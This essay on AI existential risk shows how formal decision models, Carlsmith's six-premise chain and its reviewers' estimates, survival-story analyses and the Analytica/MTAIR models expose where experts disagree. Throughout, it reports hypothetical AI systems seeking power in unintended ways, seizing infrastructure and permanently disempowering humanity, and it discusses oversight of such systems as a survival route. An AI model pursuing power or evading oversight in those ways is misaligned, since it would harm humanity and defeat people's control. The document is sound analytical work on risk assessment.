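# Formal decision models as tools for making disagreements about AI risk explicit

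## How a decision model shows where two people disagree

A decision model formally describes a choice by listing the options, the possible outcomes, and the probability and value of each outcome. The options can then be ranked from these inputs. Decision analysis is the discipline of building such models, and companies use it to set bids and plan new products. McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, trace its ideas to Bernoulli in the early 1700s and its practice to the years after the Second World War, when computers let analysts take on very complex problems. Keeney, in *Decision Analysis*, calls it "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex for common sense to handle informally.

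In recent years researchers have applied these methods to the question of whether advanced AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and what to do if it could. People who study the question disagree enormously. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, one expert may estimate a probability at 15 percent while another estimates the same probability at 80 percent. The two figures show little about why the experts disagree, and nothing about what either would do. To build a decision model, each expert has to write down the premises, meaning every probability, value, definition, causal link or other input that the conclusion depends on. A premise is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their conclusion.

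### The argument about AI

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reduces the case for expecting AI to cause one to three claims. First, it is possible to build a machine that far exceeds humans in the abilities needed to take over the world. Second, people could do so in the not-too-distant future. Third, unless developers make sure that the machine's goals fit human values, it may form very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. An AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend is misaligned. Häggström considers the second claim the most open to reasonable debate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has split a similar argument into more premises and assigned a probability to each. Someone who accepts all three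 of Häggström's claims accepts that there is a risk, but can still question how large it is and whether any available policy would reduce it with acceptable downsides.

### The parts of a model

*Decision Theory* (Hansson, 1994) introduces the parts of a decision model with the example of a traveller who can take an umbrella or leave it at home. Rain is outside the traveller's control, and an outcome is the combined result of the option and the weather. Suppose the traveller gives a value of 15 to taking the umbrella in any weather (dry clothes, heavy suitcase), 18 to leaving it at home on a dry day and 0 to getting soaked. The expected value of an option is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. With a 10 percent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, which is higher than the 15 for taking it. With a 50 percent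 chance, the expected value of leaving it drops to 9, so the traveller should take the umbrella.

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, but this rule is also a premise, and a person can reject it. Hansson notes that its usual defence appeals to the long run. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people a year will survive, because there are enough accidents for chance to even out. That defence fails for a unique event such as an existential catastrophe. McNamee and Celona add that most people become averse to risk as the stakes rise.

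Now suppose that a developer must choose between proceeding at once with a very powerful AI system and delaying it. A good future is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. If the developer proceeds, catastrophe follows with probability p, so the expected value of proceeding is 1 − p. A delay leaves time for safety work, which multiplies the risk by a factor r and brings it to rp. It also postpones the benefits, at the cost of a share c of the good future's value. Delay is the better option when

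(1 − rp)(1 − c) > 1 − p.

Both p and rp are conditional probabilities: p is the chance of catastrophe given that the developer proceeds, and rp is the chance given that the developer waits.

Analysts often draw a decision model as an influence diagram before they add numbers. According to the handbook appendix *Influence Diagrams*, Howard and Matheson devised this notation so that both people and computers could understand it. In McNamee and Celona's conventions, a rectangle represents the developer's choice, an oval represents the uncertain event of catastrophe, and an octagon represents the value of the result. An arrow from the rectangle to the oval means that whoever supplies the probability of catastrophe knows which option the developer chose. Another arrow runs from the oval to the octagon because catastrophe destroys the value, and a third runs from the rectangle to the octagon because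 delay reduces the value by c even if no catastrophe occurs. No arrow runs from the oval to the rectangle because the developer has to choose before finding out whether catastrophe will occur.

Leaving out an arrow is also a claim. Shachter points out in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that a missing arrow means one thing is irrelevant to another given the rest of the diagram, while an arrow means only that the first might be relevant to the second.

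One of McNamee and Celona's rules is that a diagram has a single decision-maker and a single measure of value. Two people who disagree can use the same diagram, but each has to fill it in separately.

### Four people and one equation

Ann thinks proceeding carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. She thinks a delay would halve that risk but reduce the value of a good future by 2 percent. For her, delay has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 and proceeding has an expected value of 0.900, so she prefers delay. Ben, Cara and Dan each differ from her on one input, and all three prefer to proceed.

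| | p | r | c | Delay | Proceed | Prefers | Delay wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.931 | 0.900 | delay | 0.039 |
| Ben | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.975 | 0.990 | proceed | 0.039 |
| Cara | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.892 | 0.900 | proceed | 0.169 |
| Dan | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.893 | 0.900 | proceed | 0.113 |

Ann, Cara and Dan would all put the probability of doom at 10 percent if developers press on, but they do not want the same policy. Even a much higher probability does not settle which policy someone prefers. Someone who put p at 0.5 but thought that a delay would remove only a hundredth of the danger (r = 0.99, with c still at 0.02) would prefer to proceed, because the expected value would be 0.500 for proceeding and 0.495 for delaying. A "p(doom)" is vaguer still when it is quoted without the option it assumes. If Ann thinks delay and no delay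 are equally likely, her overall probability of catastrophe is 7.5 percent, the average of 10 percent without a delay and 5 percent with one, but her choice does not depend on that figure.

Ben, Cara and Dan would all vote to proceed, and a pollster would group them together, but their reasons conflict. Ben thinks Cara exaggerates the danger of the technology tenfold, and Cara thinks Ben's faith in extra safety work is naive. Evidence that safety researchers make good use of extra time could persuade Cara to delay, but not Ben, because even a delay that removed all the risk would give him 0.98, against 0.99 for proceeding. Evidence that the risk of proceeding is 12 percent would persuade Ben to delay, if he believed it, and also Dan (0.884 for delay against 0.880), but Cara would still want to proceed (0.874 for delay against 0.880).

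The last column of the table comes from solving the inequality for p. Delay is the better choice when p is greater than c / (1 − r(1 − c)). With Ann's other inputs, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.51, or about 3.9 percent. She could halve her estimate of the risk and still want to wait, so arguing with her over whether it is 10 percent or 7 percent would not change her choice.

Häggström discusses a threshold of this kind, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter". It is the highest probability of extinction from AI at which that person would still let development continue. Aaronson sets his own at 2 percent because he thinks much else threatens humanity and AI might be what saves it. If halting AI removed all of its risk, r would be 0 and the threshold would equal c. On that assumption, Aaronson's 2 percent would mean he thinks stopping would forfeit 2 percent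 of the value of a good future. Somebody else could arrive at the same 2 percent by believing that a delay would halve the risk and forfeit about 1 percent of that value, so the threshold alone doesn't show which of these a person believes.

### Testing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how far the conclusion moves. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development* (Porgo, Norris and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes one-way analysis, which varies a single parameter, from multi-way analysis, which varies several at once. One-way analysis of Ann's position shows that she would switch to proceeding if p fell below 0.039, if r rose above 0.82 or if c rose above 0.053. Dan's value for c is 0.06, just above Ann's threshold, so the two are much closer than their opposite votes suggest.

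One-way analysis can also make a position look more robust than it is. Ann still prefers delay if only p falls to 0.06 or only r rises to 0.7. If both change, proceeding comes out slightly ahead (0.940 against 0.939). A critic may therefore change her choice by partly persuading her on both points, without fully winning either argument.

Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, describes how this kind of test settled a dispute on the board of a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The board had rejected any change to the design for 11 months. Phillips built a decision tree with the managing director and his staff, and it favoured a new design. At the next meeting, board members disputed various probabilities and financial figures, and a portable computer recalculated the result for each objection. The result would have reversed only if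 three changes were made together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new product that day, still without agreement on the inputs. Phillips concludes more generally that a group can agree on what to do next while disagreeing about much of what goes into the model. That seems right when the conclusion is robust, as it was for the manufacturer. For Ann and her friends, each of the three disagreements reverses the result by itself, so the exercise instead shows them precisely what they should be arguing about.

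### Facts, values and structure

Some of these inputs are factual premises, such as whether a delay would halve the risk. These questions can be very hard to answer. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, remarks that it is intrinsically difficult to show that an effect is absent or that an event is impossible. Ben faces this difficulty if Ann demands proof that the system is safe.

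Other inputs are value premises that no experiment will settle, such as the choice to score every good future as 1 and every catastrophe as 0. The cost c combines factual and value premises. Suppose Ann and Dan agree that a delay would deprive people now alive of 6 percent of the good that AI would bring them, and that later generations would lose nothing. Dan counts only people now alive, so his c is 0.06. Ann gives them a third of the total weight and later generations the rest, so hers is 0.02. They agree on every fact and still choose differently. If Dan had instead reached 0.06 because he expects a longer delay than Ann does, their disagreement would be factual. The equation cannot distinguish the two cases unless c is split into its factual and value parts.

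Decision analysts commonly use weights of this sort. *Multiple-Objective Decision Analysis Involving Multiple Stakeholders* cites water planning in Arizona among the cases in which analysts could describe the parties' differences as different weights on a shared list of objectives. With existential risk, the weights can affect the result far more than anything else in the model. Häggström takes a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. With the same probability, the toll rises to 10 billion if the count also includes the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future, a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Decision analysis does not determine which total to use. Hansson observes that decision theory takes a standard of value as given and leaves the choice of standard to moral philosophy.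 McNamee and Celona warn that setting values for a whole society is much harder than setting them for a firm.

Another distinction is between parameters and structure. A parameter is a number in the model, such as p, r or c. The structure is which quantities the model contains and how they are connected. *The state of macro-energy systems research* gives an example from energy modelling, where the cost of a solar panel is a parameter and the mathematical form of a consumer's preferences is structure. The paper adds that energy modellers have historically paid more attention to parameters.

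Neglecting a model's structure can be expensive. Shachter describes how the accepted model of contract bidding, from 1956, implicitly assumed that once a company knows its own bid, its rivals' bids provide no further information about what the contract is worth. But every bid is based on an imperfect estimate of the same unknown value, so winning is a sign that the winner's estimate was too high. Three analysts found the mistake in 1971, after oil companies had overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases along the Gulf Coast. The model was missing a connection, so better numbers would not have helped, and varying parameters does not expose this kind of error. Porgo and colleagues recommend comparing the results of models with different structures.

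### What the example leaves out

The equation covers only one developer. If others are building similar systems, a delay by the most careful developer may let a less careful one take the lead. r could then exceed 1, and waiting would increase the risk in addition to the losses from delay. Ann could include her guess about rivals in r, but then a dispute about geopolitics would look like a dispute about safety research. Shachter's approach is cleaner because it enters another person's choice in the diagram as an uncertainty with its own probability.

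The example also includes only one decision. Häggström warns that whoever accepts a 2 percent risk for one AI release will presumably accept it for the next, and at that rate, if the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 releases is below one half. Later decisions can also reduce the risk, because people learn in the meantime. Suppose that by the end of a delay, tests would reveal with certainty whether the system would cause a catastrophe, and that abandoning it would still leave a future worth 0.5. Cara, who thinks that delay barely reduces the danger, would then value delay at 0.98 × (0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5) = 0.936, well above the 0.900 she gets from proceeding. She now prefers delay, even though her three numbers are the same, because the diagram has gained a second decision and an arrow from the test result into it. Analysts call the worth of such a test result the value of information.

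Finally, people may dispute the equation itself. Someone who shares Aaronson's worry about other threats will want to add a term for catastrophes that earlier AI would have averted. A 4 percent chance of such a catastrophe during the delay would lower Ann's 0.931 to 0.894 and reverse her choice. Others object to the form of the calculation. Häggström argues that AI companies should not go ahead without the democratically legitimate consent of the population at large, even if their plans would turn out well. No values of p, r or c can represent that objection, because someone who holds it could accept all of Ben's numbers and still deny that the developer may proceed.

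## Carlsmith's chain of premises and the reviewers who filled it in

Ann put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, but her equation doesn't show how she arrived at that figure. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) shows one way to build such a figure from its parts. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It concerns one kind of existential catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems and those systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

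Carlsmith considers systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. And they have strategic awareness, meaning those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. A system can qualify without outperforming humans at everything.

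Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that can plan and has strategic awareness has a reason to seek power, even if its developers never intended it to. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, and it is why Carlsmith treats AI differently from other dangerous technologies. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up.

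### The six premises

Carlsmith gives each of his six premises a probability conditional on all the earlier ones. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises hold.

| By 2070: | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
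| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

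Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent and says he would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit every premise. The third and fifth premises lower the result most. On the third, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any conditions. But a system only has to behave well in the conditions it will actually meet, and he thinks training and testing might achieve that. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than a disaster that ends human control. Governments and companies could still respond with recalls, laws or even global bans.

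The sixth premise is partly a value judgment. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, loosely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilization. Someone who expected AI systems to create a good future of their own could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth.

Carlsmith puts little weight on the exact figures. When he tried low and high inputs, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Shorter timelines alone cannot explain the increase, because setting the first premise to 100 percent raises the product only to 7.9 percent. He must also have become more worried about a later premise or about scenarios outside the chain. In November 2025, when he left to join the AI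 company Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was "substantially more worried about classic existential risk from misalignment" than the median view there.

### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to assess the draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and later added to them. The collection now covers twelve reviewers, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. The table shows figures for Carlsmith and ten of the reviewers. All are percentages except those in the last row.

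| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Own overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
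| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Highest divided by lowest | 9 | 4.5 | 800 | 9.5 | 190 | 2 | 3 million |

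Kokotajlo's overall estimate is about three million times Thorstad's. Most of that gap comes from the third and fifth premises, where Thorstad's answers of 0.1 and 0.5 percent are hundreds of times lower than Kokotajlo's. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. His later paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* develops the first objection, raising five challenges to the mathematical results that others have offered in support of instrumental convergence.

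The other nine reviewers in the table differ less, and no single premise accounts for most of the difference. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, the first, third and fifth premises each account for about a quarter of the variation in their products. The premise about incentives, whether companies will want APS systems, accounts for about 1 percent, so a debate about it would have addressed almost none of the difference between these reviewers' products.

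The table omits two reviewers because they did not complete the chain. One, an anonymous computer scientist, was hesitant about the definition of APS systems and left the third premise blank, but still put the overall risk below 0.001 percent. The other, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, explains in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that his concept of a dangerous AI system does not quite fit Carlsmith's definition. He worked instead from a shorter version in the report's appendix, which has three premises: that APS systems become feasible, that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive, and that deployed misaligned ones disempower humanity catastrophically. Soares gave these 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a product of 77 percent. Carlsmith's own figures are 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again come to about 5 percent,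 and he differs most from Soares on the last premise.

### Two pairs of reviewers

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at 2 percent, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will build APS systems by 2070 but thinks that trillion-dollar damage is almost certain if they do and the alignment premise holds. The engineer thinks APS systems are very likely and hard to align, but expects early accidents to prompt corrections before the damage gets that large. If both learned that APS systems were definitely coming and changed no other estimate, the product of Wallace's probabilities would rise from 1.7 to 17 percent, and the engineer's from 2.3 to 2.5 percent.

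Garfinkel and Lifland's total estimates differ by a factor of about 74 (0.4 percent against 30 percent). They disagree most about alignment. Garfinkel finds it plausible that developers will easily select for systems that do not seek power, and gives the third premise 15 percent against Lifland's 75. If Garfinkel adopted Lifland's figure for that premise, his total would rise only to 2 percent. Adopting Lifland's figure for disempowerment as well would raise it to 5.4 percent, and then adopting his figure for feasibility would raise it to 11.7 percent. The other three premises account for the remaining gap. So no single premise is a crux, if a crux has to bring one of them close to the other's estimate. But if Garfinkel would support some precaution only if the risk were at least 1 percent, the dispute over alignment would be a crux for that decision.

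### Is a chain biased towards low answers?

Soares thought that even his 77 percent was probably too low, partly because he had not properly allowed for the "multi-stage fallacy". This is the idea that splitting a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Carlsmith credits the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and discusses two ways this could happen.

People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the overall probability. Someone who never goes above 90 percent on a premise can reach at most 53 percent with six premises and 35 percent with ten.

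People may also fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. Suppose that institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that a catastrophe takes three failures in a row. Each failure has a 20 percent chance if institutions are competent and an 80 percent chance if they are not. Each failure therefore has a 50 percent chance on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. The correct answer is 26 percent, because the first failure is evidence of incompetence and makes the later ones more likely. Kokotajlo raised this kind of worry in his review, where his probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44 percent but his overall estimate is 65 percent.

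As a partial check, Carlsmith wrote the three-premise version and others based on the chance that things go well at each step, and he made all his answers agree at about 5 percent. He admits that this does little to remove the bias, since he was already used to thinking in six premises. He also points out that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. Authors also divide the argument into premises differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto a list that includes the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment, which is not a separate premise in Carlsmith's chain.

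Soares also objects to the direction of Carlsmith's argument. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which catastrophe requires all six conditions, with a 2022 essay by Soares in which any one of several conditions is enough. Carlsmith's model treats humanity as safe if any one of the six conditions fails, but Soares doesn't believe that every such failure would lead to safety. He expects people to respond so incompetently that they could fail even if alignment were not especially hard. He also doubts that there will be many useful warnings, because he expects few systems to be capable enough to do great damage and still weak enough for people to correct. He thinks the argument for survival should be the long chain, because many things have to go right. Lifland similarly wanted Carlsmith's report to focus on what winning would require.

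If someone never assigns any condition a probability above 90 percent, their estimate of the risk depends a great deal on whether the conditions are for catastrophe or for survival. They would put the risk at 53 percent or less if six conditions must all hold for catastrophe, but at 47 percent or more if six must all hold for survival.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who has since joined Anthropic, and others reply that demanding a full set of conditions for survival rules out the possibility that people might do badly on several and survive anyway. In 2025 Karnofsky gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if humanity stayed reckless. To see how much this requirement matters, suppose that five safeguards each have an independent 70 percent chance of working. The probability of survival is 17 percent if all five must work and 84 percent if any three are enough.

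In Carlsmith's report, muddling through could mean that AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure, people contain the damage, and each incident leads to stricter rules, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries. This possibility seems a fair objection to treating every condition as indispensable. It does not show that safeguards against AI can replace one another, and neither kind of list settles whether they can.

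### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin at the other end. They take the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and will then destroy humanity, and ask what could make it fail. They find four possibilities:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so.
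- With alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- With oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues see serious problems with each. The amount of money and talent going into AI makes a technical plateau doubtful. A ban would have to hold worldwide while every country and company had an incentive to break it. Indifference to humans would be enough for alignment, but even indifferent systems might compete with people for resources. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, and every method they consider depends at some point on a fallible person or device.

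Destruction requires all four stories to fail, so its probability is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. If each story has a 0.5 chance of failing, the risk is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or about 6 percent. A 0.9 chance for each gives 0.9⁴ = 0.656, or 66 percent, and a 0.1 chance gives one in ten thousand. Someone who trusts mainly in alignment might give the four stories a 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent chance of success, in the order above. That makes the risk 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6 percent. Cappelen and colleagues also imagine a pessimist who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance of success. They report a risk of 24 to 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32 percent, because 0.75⁴ = 0.316.

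They use the formula to challenge optimists. Someone who is 80 percent confident of a plateau still needs to be at least 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would work to keep the risk at or below 5 percent.

The survival-story calculation has the same mathematical form as Carlsmith's, although it looks like the reverse. In both, the probability of catastrophe is a product of conditional probabilities. Humanity survives if any one of Carlsmith's premises is false, or if any one survival story is true, so a longer list tends to give a lower risk. Soares's complaint about direction therefore applies to both. They differ on futures that nobody thought to list, which Carlsmith's calculation leaves out of the risk and the survival-story calculation counts as destruction.

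The two models also estimate the probability of different events. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not a world where AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of personal freedom. Carlsmith would very probably call that world a catastrophe if humans had lost power permanently and against their will. So his 5 percent and the 6 percent from four even chances do not confirm each other.

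### The critics and the reply

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) argues that a list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, because it may leave some out, while a chain of conditions for catastrophe gives a lower bound, because it may miss other routes to catastrophe. His example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned, in which each prevents the others from taking over. He argues that adding a fifth category for "everything else" would not help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of. Dung recommends using both methods together. If the lower bound were above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong. This test works only if both methods use the same date and definition of catastrophe, and if their input probabilities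 are sound.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, and they are happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare the problem to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd for the friend to miss the party for a reason that isn't on it. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people know from experience why guests stay away, but nobody has lived alongside superhuman AI. The size of the error depends on the missing story's chance of success. A 50 percent chance would halve any of their totals, while a 10 percent chance would reduce it by only a tenth.

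Another critic, Rory Svarc, defends the alignment story by pointing out that countries have conflicting goals and seek power but don't inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which requires the two sides to be comparably strong.

Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics questions whether a plateau would end the danger. Vredenburgh has in mind risks that build up gradually, as when many connected banks become fragile before a financial crisis and a shock brings them down together. AI systems of modest ability, spread through politics, the economy and the military, could weaken society in a similar way. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years would count as powerful, so a world with such AI would not be at a technical plateau. This preserves the formula but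 makes the first probability, that of a technical plateau, much harder to estimate, because anyone estimating it must now judge the slow social effects of weak AI as well as the limits of the science.

### From a chain to a decision

The four stories imply different policies. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because no disaster occurs, no ban follows, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. Someone who mainly hopes for a ban might therefore work harder to turn accidents into political support for one, while someone who relies on oversight would try to prevent every accident. Cappelen and colleagues stress that they do not support causing accidents. Vredenburgh adds that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a mere means.

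But neither chain contains a choice between options, and Carlsmith says he does not compare ways of reducing the risk. His 40 percent for the fifth premise already includes a guess about how governments and companies will respond to a disaster. His 5 percent is therefore closer in kind to Ann's overall figure of 7.5 percent, which averaged over what the developer might do, than to her p, the risk if the developer proceeds, or her rp, the risk if it waits. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* later built an interactive model on the chain, with distributions fitted to the reviewers' estimates.

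Before entering any probabilities, anyone who uses a chain of premises has accepted its deadline, its definition of catastrophe, its treatment of futures nobody has listed, and its assumption about whether one success is enough for survival. People who agree on those points can use the chain to find where they differ, as Garfinkel and Lifland could. Soares and Carlsmith could see that one of them gave 95 percent to disempowerment and the other 20. But they also disagreed about how many things have to go right, and neither could express that disagreement as a probability for any of the premises.

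## The Analytica model that combines conflicting experts

A diagram can show disagreements about how premises fit together, such as the one between Soares and Carlsmith. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a map of the hypotheses that divide AI safety researchers, with arrows showing which ones bear on which. Two years later the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, set out to extend their map. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, David Manheim (2021) says the project also aimed to turn the map into software that could hold probabilities and help people plan.

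### From a map to a calculator

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the team's map, which starts with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, then covers the technologies that might lead to machines of roughly human ability and how fast their abilities might grow from there. The map also covers whether training could produce a system with an objective of its own, the possible effects of safety research, and how people could lose control.

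Researchers disagree, for example, about whether a highly capable machine would act as an agent. If it would, it is more likely to try to improve itself or design a successor. That makes a sudden jump in ability more plausible, which in turn makes a catastrophe more likely. Two people who disagree about the catastrophe can follow the model's arrows back to the first question they answer differently.

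For the quantitative part, the team planned to collect probabilities from experts, let users replace them, and run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with random inputs. A user could then have seen, for instance, how the value of a line of alignment research changes if computer hardware improves faster. The project did not reach that stage. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth post of the series, the team was still asking readers how to collect estimates. The 2022 report describes only an initial software version that could accept probabilities.

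*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), by Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander, presents a model that is smaller than the MTAIR map but performs calculations. They built it in Analytica, a program that calculates directly from an influence diagram, and put it online for anyone to change. They used Carlsmith's six premises as one detailed account of the risk and added simple ways of handling disagreement about it, rather than filling in the whole MTAIR map. They hoped to add rival accounts later and treat them as competing experts.

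### Five steps to one number

A user picks a deadline and sets a slider for each of the six premises. The program then multiplies the six probabilities, which gives 0.37 percent in the example that Martin and colleagues show.

Next, the user can select any of Carlsmith's reviewers and compare their results.

The third step adds meta-uncertainty, a probability distribution over the probability estimates. For each premise, the program converts the reviewers' answers to logits. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 2.2, 99 percent becomes 4.6 and 10 percent becomes −2.2. Logits can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity, so the program can fit a normal distribution to them. It centres this distribution on the reviewers' median and gives it the same variance as their logits. Converting the logits back to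 probabilities produces a "logit-normal" distribution, which stays between 0 and 100 percent. The program then draws an answer to each premise from these distributions, multiplies the six answers, and repeats the process.

The fourth step brings in the outside view, meaning the record of similar cases, as opposed to the inside view of Carlsmith's step-by-step mechanism. Martin and colleagues discuss five arguments, which they group under two inputs:

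- Humans displaced other species because they were more intelligent, so more intelligent machines may displace humans. Alan Turing was already discussing this idea in the 1950s.
- Earlier predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, even when people backed them with detailed arguments. One reason is that people hear a warning about what will happen if nobody acts, treat it as a forecast, and forget that somebody may act.
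- If the present century is a random draw from all of history, it is unlikely to be the most important one. Karnofsky replies that economic growth at the current rate cannot last more than a few thousand years, so the present is unusual in any case.
- Long-range forecasts have a doubtful record, especially when they rest on abstract concepts and nobody can check them along the way.
- People often overestimate how much a new technology will transform society. One team of forecasters expected AI to go through another plateau this decade, which has not happened so far.

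The user gives each input a credence, from 0 if the arguments imply no risk to 1 if they imply certain catastrophe.

Finally, the user sets weights. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, so giving the Carlsmith-based model a weight of 3 makes it count three times as much. Other weights divide influence between the user and the individual reviewers, and between the two outside-view inputs. The program then merges everything into a single probability of existential catastrophe.

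### What does a weight mean?

Martin and colleagues do not give the formula for merging the views in their post, and the choice of formula can matter a great deal. If the Carlsmith-based model gives 40 percent, the outside view gives 0.1 percent, and the weights are equal, the ordinary average is 20 percent, but averaging the logits gives 2.5 percent. A user who sets both weights to 1 has not specified which average to use.

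A weight of 3 to 1 could mean a 75 percent chance that the Carlsmith-based figure is the right one to trust and a 25 percent chance that the outside-view figure is, which would justify an ordinary weighted average. But some outside-view arguments don't supply a rival figure. The poor record of futurism is a reason to distrust a detailed forecast, but it doesn't tell anyone what to believe instead. A user who enters a low credence on that basis has replaced "this forecast is unreliable" with the different claim "this will probably not happen". Averaging in the outside view can also count the same doubt twice, if a reviewer has already given a premise a low probability because past alarms were false.

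Another problem is that the weights on individual reviewers can only express how much the user trusts each person's judgment, because no reviewer has a record of predicting whether machines will disempower humanity. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can earn a high weight through thousands of past forecasts.

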